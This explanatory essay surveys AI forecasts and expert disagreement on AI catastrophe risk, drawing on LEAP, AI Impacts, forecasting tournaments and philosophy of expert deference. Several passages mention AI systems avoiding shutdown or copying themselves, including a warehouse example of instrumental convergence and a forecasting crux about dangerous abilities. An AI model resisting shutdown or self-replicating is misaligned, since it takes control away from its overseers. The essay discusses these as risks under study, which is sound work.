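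The public expects slower progress than experts do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On a question using this measure, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Portfolio reports that the public has predicted less progress than experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

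LEAP's public respondents predict slower AI progress than the experts do, and fewer of them expect AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years (42%, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters). This counts against one version of the ignorance claim, that films have frightened people by making AI seem more powerful than it is, because we would expect people misled in that way to predict faster progress than the experts. But people who agree to fill in forecasting surveys may not resemble the general public. Respondents to Pew's 2024 survey were much less hopeful, although Pew asked earlier and worded the question differently.

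LEAP's experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less. Most panellists have not changed their views much. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. On average, experts raised their ratings by 0.2 levels and superforecasters by 0.39.

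### What 23% meant

In one of LEAP's first questions, panellists compared three possible scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, a 23% chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the survey's slow world assumed fast progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic argued that without an option for stagnation, panellists might take rapid progress as their starting point. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that panellists only had to choose the best match,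 so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists had complained that the slow world had already arrived. Neither side could show how large the effect was without testing a second version of the question.

The critic's other objection was stronger, and it led to a correction. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each world in 2030, not how likely each world was. Suppose Anna is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but only Ben believes there is a 23% chance of a rapid world.

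After a blogger called titotal also objected, the institute changed its wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and the institute made the same correction in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on what the panel will say, but it doesn't have this fault because panellists gave a probability that more than half would agree.

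### Who has been right

The first people to predict human-level AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950, for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The dates experts gave were similar to those from non-experts, and then-current predictions resembled ones that had already failed.

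Today's figures fall in the same range, which is a little worrying. AI Impacts' date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and LEAP's 2050 was 24 years away. But a forecast that is always twenty years off gets a year later every year, whereas AI Impacts' date has become 19 years earlier since 2016. Armstrong and Sotala's evidence also makes forecasters look too eager, because only predictions of early dates had expired by 2012. Anyone who predicted AI by 1990 had been proved wrong by then, but a prediction of 2060 couldn't yet be.

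AI researchers' forecast for at least one smaller milestone was too late rather than too early. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was producing passable ones by the end of 2022. They also expected AI to drive a truck better than a person by 2027, a date that hasn't arrived yet.

The most detailed recent test of AI forecasts comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked people around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected it.

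| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
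| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The median forecast was almost exact on two of them, too high on one and too low on the other two. The mathematics forecast was probably easier to get right than the table suggests. OpenAI's new o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after releasing the survey, so some forecasters knew about the jump.

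They did worse on revenue, which grew faster than almost any of them had expected. The starting figure was out of date, because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Public concern, by contrast, grew much less than they expected.

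Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and averages the results, so lower is better. The medians score (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lack skill, and even if their forecasts are well calibrated, events they give a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

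LEAP's experts have mostly erred by underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 they predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The result looks less dramatic given a reader's note on the same post that the set had 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

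Something similar happened during the eighth wave of the survey. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. Before the survey closed, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

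These early results are also skewed, but in the opposite direction from Armstrong and Sotala's. A forecast of 33% by 2030 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. The first long-range forecasts to fail will therefore be those that expected slow progress, even if the panel as a whole is right.

### Faster forecasts and later ones

People at AI companies tend to give earlier dates than the panel. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That is more than 20 years before the LEAP panel's median of 2050 for AGI, though LEAP defines AGI differently.

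The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects rapid change. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automating AI research causes a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI reports that co-author Eli Lifland later gave a median date for AGI of about 2031. In November 2026 the group published an update called *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The title suggests that the forecasters had moved away from 2027 and then returned to it.

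On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025. Metaculus's definition includes assembling a model car, which LEAP's definition of AGI does not require, yet the Metaculus date is well over a decade earlier than LEAP's. The volunteers may know something the experts don't, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to volunteer forecasts about it.

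These later dates came in a year when the median forecaster in AI Digest's survey was roughly right about benchmarks. Forecasters can agree about progress on benchmarks and still disagree about progress towards AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI attributes the gap between his view and Lifland's to a disagreement about how much benchmark scores reveal, rather than how fast they will rise.

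The 2025 forecasting scores can't settle that argument, because people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, who were very slightly ahead. A forecaster's accuracy in 2025 therefore gives a layperson a reason to trust her predictions of next year's test scores, but hardly any reason to prefer her date for AGI.

### From test scores to society

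A benchmark can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. RE-Bench is meant to measure skill at AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real researchers work on several things at once in programs with millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that AI has become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than even a very bullish group expected. But a company may pay for a tool long before it reorganises anyone's job around it.

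Forecasts about society are harder to score, and few of their target dates have passed. LEAP's experts expect generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. But the public expects tiny, very valuable companies sooner than experts do. It gave even odds that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2031, while experts gave even odds by 2032 and superforecasters by 2033. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a less demanding prediction, that billion-dollar companies with ten people are coming "pretty soon", but it can't be checked because it gives no date.

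A correct forecast about society may not show that the forecaster understood AI's part in it. The median expert expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blame AI for the low share and others blame the wider economy. If the share is still 7% in 2030, both groups will have been right about the number, but economists will still have to work out how much AI contributed to the low share.

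## How likely experts think catastrophe is, and why they disagree

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 of the respondents answered this question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares used these figures as a comparison for their Harvard audience.

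The answers were lopsided. Half of the researchers said 5% or less, so for the overall average to be 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster or that many researchers see a far larger one.

The newest survey, from December 2024, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion probably moved less than the median did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in the middle of the group can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. About a quarter (26%) gave at least 25%.

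A researcher can think catastrophe is fairly likely without wanting a slowdown. When AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Most of them also worry more about other harms than about extinction. 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That question was open-ended, though, and a researcher could name fraud as their main concern and still think extinction has a 10% chance.

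Smaller surveys show the same spread. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

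Chatbots' estimates vary much less than experts' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% across 241 models, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers warn that these aren't independent judgements, because the models have probably absorbed published expert polls. Asking a chatbot may therefore not be an independent check on the experts' figure.

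### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates also vary because researchers ask about disasters of very different sizes. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel considered a fairly small one for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The public gave the lowest estimate, even though critics accuse it of exaggerating the danger. Its lower estimate fits with its expectation of slower progress.

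The institute then asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
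|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

LEAP's 10% in the last row and the similar median in the newest AI Impacts survey describe different things. LEAP's figure assumes rapid progress and includes disasters that most of humanity would survive. It excludes a future in which AI takes control without killing many people, which the AI Impacts figure includes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses could qualify, while LEAP's larger disaster would kill more than 800 million people. The paper describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025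 and 2030 under business as usual.

The Delphi experts also seem much gloomier than LEAP's about losses of $100 billion. LEAP's experts gave their smaller event a median 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2031 at about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). By comparison, if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The Delphi risks surely aren't independent, and they include slow harms such as inequality, which LEAP's forecasters might not count as an event. Readers can't tell which of these estimates a headline refers to if it says only "catastrophe".

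### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied whether argument can lead experts to agree. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change one another's minds.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for being right, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast. It wanted to learn whether those skills are early signs of reliability about the distant future.

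The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined. The last row of this table shows the estimates for AI alone, and the experts' figure in that row comes from the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
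| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates differed by the most percentage points on AI and the fewest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats, so part of the disagreement seems to have been about how easily humanity could be wiped out by any cause.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants blamed the format in their comments on the announcement. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads could work for such a complicated subject. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best able to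 explain the specialist arguments had left.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower numbers. These participants may have had better judgement in general, but people with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what others think.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened in AI:

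| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave the actual results higher probabilities. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. Improvements in the same kind of system produced all four, so together they should count for much less than that.

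Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were about equally accurate. Climate technology helps to explain why. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and the experts were again less accurate. The superforecasters had predicted less change than the experts in these cases, which made their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate. So a layperson can't conclude from the scores that either group has the better method for every technology.

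Individual forecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

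The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results did not show whose long-range views to trust, as the institute had hoped they would. If the best forecasters had mostly given high estimates of extinction risk, or mostly low ones, a layperson would have had some reason to lean the same way. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, and a link might appear then.

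### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* it recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists. They were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, including on video calls.

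At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The participants' arguments may explain little of even this slight narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they had done so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

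The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

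The effect is so small for a mathematical reason. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after a test, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. For example, a worried expert at 20% who thinks a test is equally likely to find dangerous abilities or not might go up to 30% if it finds them and down to 10% if it doesn't. A sceptic near zero would hardly move either way. If he also thinks the results equally likely, both expect the gap between them to become either about 30 points or about 10, which averages to the current 20. On average, a test can bring two such people closer only if they disagree about how likely each result is, and these groups mostly agreed about the next few years.

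The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments for the danger, but said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously. The attack on Hugging Face was roughly this kind of demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The concerned group then gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The longer period and the added outcomes probably both narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from the study which mattered more. The groups did disagree about timing, as the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

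### Whether the sceptics know less

Some people attribute experts' lack of fear to ignorance, just as others attribute the public's fear to it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. For example, an AI system that runs a warehouse can't send out parcels once it's unplugged, so it has a reason to avoid being unplugged even if nobody designed it to care about its own survival.

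Only 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that.) Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that subject, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

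Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, know safety terms from their work and were far more worried than the rest, so they may account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. A person can also believe an idea without knowing its name. Of the experts, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

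A randomised part of the survey comes closer to testing the cause. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts also took only a few minutes to read, which is too short for a proper introduction to the subject.

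Unfamiliarity may explain the views of a researcher who has never looked into the question, but it can't explain those of the sceptics in the institute's eight-week study. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics still finished with an estimate of 0.12%. Concerned experts have gaps in their knowledge too. In Field's survey, the most concerned knew slightly less about the ordinary engineering of machine learning.

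Experts may also disagree because some have seen evidence that others haven't. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company staff were less sceptical than academics about explosive progress, which could be because outsiders can't yet use the companies' newest systems. But the same difference would appear if people who already expected explosive progress were keener to work at those companies.

### Different starting points

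The concerned and sceptical participants also made different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group compared the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. If that comparison is right, humanity is in danger as soon as AI is much more capable than people. Neither group could prove its view, because nobody has seen an AI more capable than humans in every respect.

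The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. The institute found that the two groups disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. If a catastrophe required all four to go badly, someone who gave each a 67% chance of doing so, given that the earlier ones had, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. Someone who gave each 19% would put it at about 0.13%. No participant gave these exact figures, but they show how two people could reach estimates more than 150 times apart without either being certain about any step.

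Expectations about the speed of AI progress seem to explain only a small part of that gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. LEAP's median expert thinks rapid progress by 2030 would make the risk over the century five times as high, which is a large effect but far smaller than the difference between the two groups.

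Economists disagree in a similar way about questions that are easier to check. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. If AI progressed rapidly, the experts expected growth of around 4% and thought the share of people working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

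Karger and colleagues then found that most of the experts' disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different beliefs about how soon such AI would exist. Two experts could therefore agree on when it will arrive and still disagree about how many people will have jobs. The study doesn't cover extinction, but it supports the eight-week project's conclusion that more accurate timelines would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

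### Who takes part

A group's median also depends on who joins it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, while 9% of its superforecasters had, according to a passage one reader quoted from the institute's report. Many people in that movement were already worried about existential risk. The Harvard audience that came to hear Soares is a more extreme case. Its average estimate before he spoke was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 on nearly the same question.

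Selection can also lower survey estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it, and so never appear in a survey of people who do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Temperament may also contribute to the disagreement. In the eight-week study, the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, which made the institute wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Both ideas are guesses, because the participants didn't take a personality test.

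Self-selection helps explain why one group's median is higher than another's, but it doesn't show that the higher median is wrong. It also means that a layperson can't reliably judge the whole field's opinion by the number of worried people at a safety conference.

### Whether society would respond in time

Some experts who give low estimates think AI could become very dangerous but expect people to act before it kills people on a vast scale. In LEAP's survey on major risks, several forecasters argued that smaller accidents would lead governments to impose protections before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The Delphi experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that number fell to five when they assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks.

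Recent events don't settle whether governments would act soon enough. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An optimist could point out that the government was willing to intervene against a leading company, and a pessimist could reply that it did so only after the models had been released, which is why the institute didn't count the suspension.

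If a forecaster thinks catastrophe is unlikely because warnings will make governments act, her estimate depends on people giving those warnings and on governments listening. Citing it as a reason to ignore the warnings misuses it because, by her reasoning, ignoring them would make catastrophe more likely.

### What the disagreement is evidence of

Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the lack of agreement is itself worrying. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They add that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, couldn't have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies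 "grow" their systems by training them, so the companies can make AI more powerful without understanding what happens inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't prove their case and advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

A less alarming interpretation is that the experts' numbers contain very little information. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". His 10% estimate in New Humanist covered thirty years and assumed weak regulation, while Yudkowsky and Soares say his independent personal assessment is above 50%. He may have had different questions in mind, or changed his view. But anyone who saw only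 one of these figures would be misled about how settled his opinion is.

Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey linked to the tournament, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they gave odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would change the experts' estimates a great deal.

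Both interpretations could be correct, because a field can be immature, dangerous and bad at estimating its own dangers. Experts would probably disagree like this about any poorly understood technology, whether it was dangerous or harmless, so their disagreement hardly helps to decide which AI is. It is stronger evidence against the idea that experts understand AI well enough to know that it is safe or that it will kill everyone. Learning how divided experts are should therefore make people more worried if they had assumed that the engineers had everything under control, and less worried if they thought that science had established our doom.

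Experts' judgments about what would raise the risk of catastrophe may be more useful than their estimates of its probability, since a forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second. LEAP's optimists and pessimists gave very different probabilities, but both said that faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving governments and the public less time to adapt.

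## When a layperson should adopt an expert's belief

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that on most subjects a layperson would be less rational if she ignored the experts and thought the question through herself. She might decide to do that after learning that well-informed people put the same danger at 20% and at 0.12%. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but he had never examined the evidence for either, and after struggling with freshman calculus he doubted that he could ever follow the physics. Nobody has time to check everything she believes, and someone who tried would end up with crude, untested and often mistaken opinions.

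Hardwig argues instead that a person can rationally hold a belief through a chain of reasons, which must end with somebody who has the evidence. For example, a cancer researcher may have good reasons to believe that a drug doesn't work. Her neighbour has never seen the studies, but if he has good reasons to believe that she has done the necessary research, Hardwig thinks his belief is rational too. The chain can be longer, as when a patient asks his doctor which heart specialist to trust.

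Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. If relying on other people's work were irrational, even the authors couldn't rationally believe their own result.

Hardwig concludes that on a subject with real experts, a layperson may raise objections but should let the experts judge those objections. The layperson may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that an expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, he must suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis, because his own casual inquiry can't settle a question that they haven't settled through careful work.

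On AI, this advice supports deferring to experts on narrow questions, such as how a model behaved in a test, and suspending belief about the chance of extinction, on which experts are divided. Suspending belief is different from treating the chance as zero, and it doesn't settle how someone should vote on a law this year.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski went further in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She holds that once a person conscientiously judges that someone else is more likely to reach the truth, the other person's belief should replace her own reasons rather than be added to them (Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). Philosophers call this preemption. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law doesn't weigh a red light against her hurry to get home. She still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't treat it as a reason to keep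 driving.

The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, is that it makes a layperson's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a layperson gives an expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules her. He is wrong as rarely as she is when he follows her, but as often as he would be on his own when he overrules her, so he would do better to follow her every time.

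Zagzebski also cites studies in which rats made better predictions than people. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only about 75% of the time. If they do so at random, they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that there are better rules than always following the expert, such as following her unless you know she is wrong. Even a person who always follows experts needn't discard his own reasons, since he could keep them and treat the expert's as stronger.

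She also thinks preemption makes some terrible beliefs rational. In her example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, she has no grounds for rejecting it. Preemption also gives a layperson no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, because if each one's belief replaces all her other reasons, she has none left for choosing between them.

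Lackey would instead treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear specialists from both sides and weigh what they say, without being told that one witness's word replaces the rest of the evidence. A good adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines a cancer doctor, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer based only on a competent colleague's word. Matilda may know that it's true, but she can't explain the diagnosis or respond to the patient's doubts, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it as his specialist.

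When experts disagree, a layperson who can't tell which one is right may still be able to choose between them by noticing who explains the subject more clearly and listens to objections. But these traits are better signs of a good teacher than of a correct opinion.

### A defence of preemption

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a different argument for Zagzebski's conclusion. A pupil called Sara learns that, according to Einstein, whether two events are simultaneous can depend on the observer. Her everyday experience suggests that this is absurd, but Einstein had everyday experience too and had already taken it into account. If Sara weighs it against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgement she knows is better than hers.

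Grundmann thinks the argument works only under three conditions:

- The layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- She has no reason to think that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field.
- She has no reason to think that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer.

He also argues that a layperson can reject some outrageous claims, because an expert's word replaces only her reasons within the expert's field, and she can still use what she knows from elsewhere. A patient whose doctor prescribes 40,000 pills an hour doesn't need medical knowledge to see that nobody could swallow that many. But a true claim can also sound ridiculous. If someone laid a rope tightly around the equator and then made it 12 metres longer, the slack would be enough to raise it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most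 people's intuition is that it would hardly rise at all.

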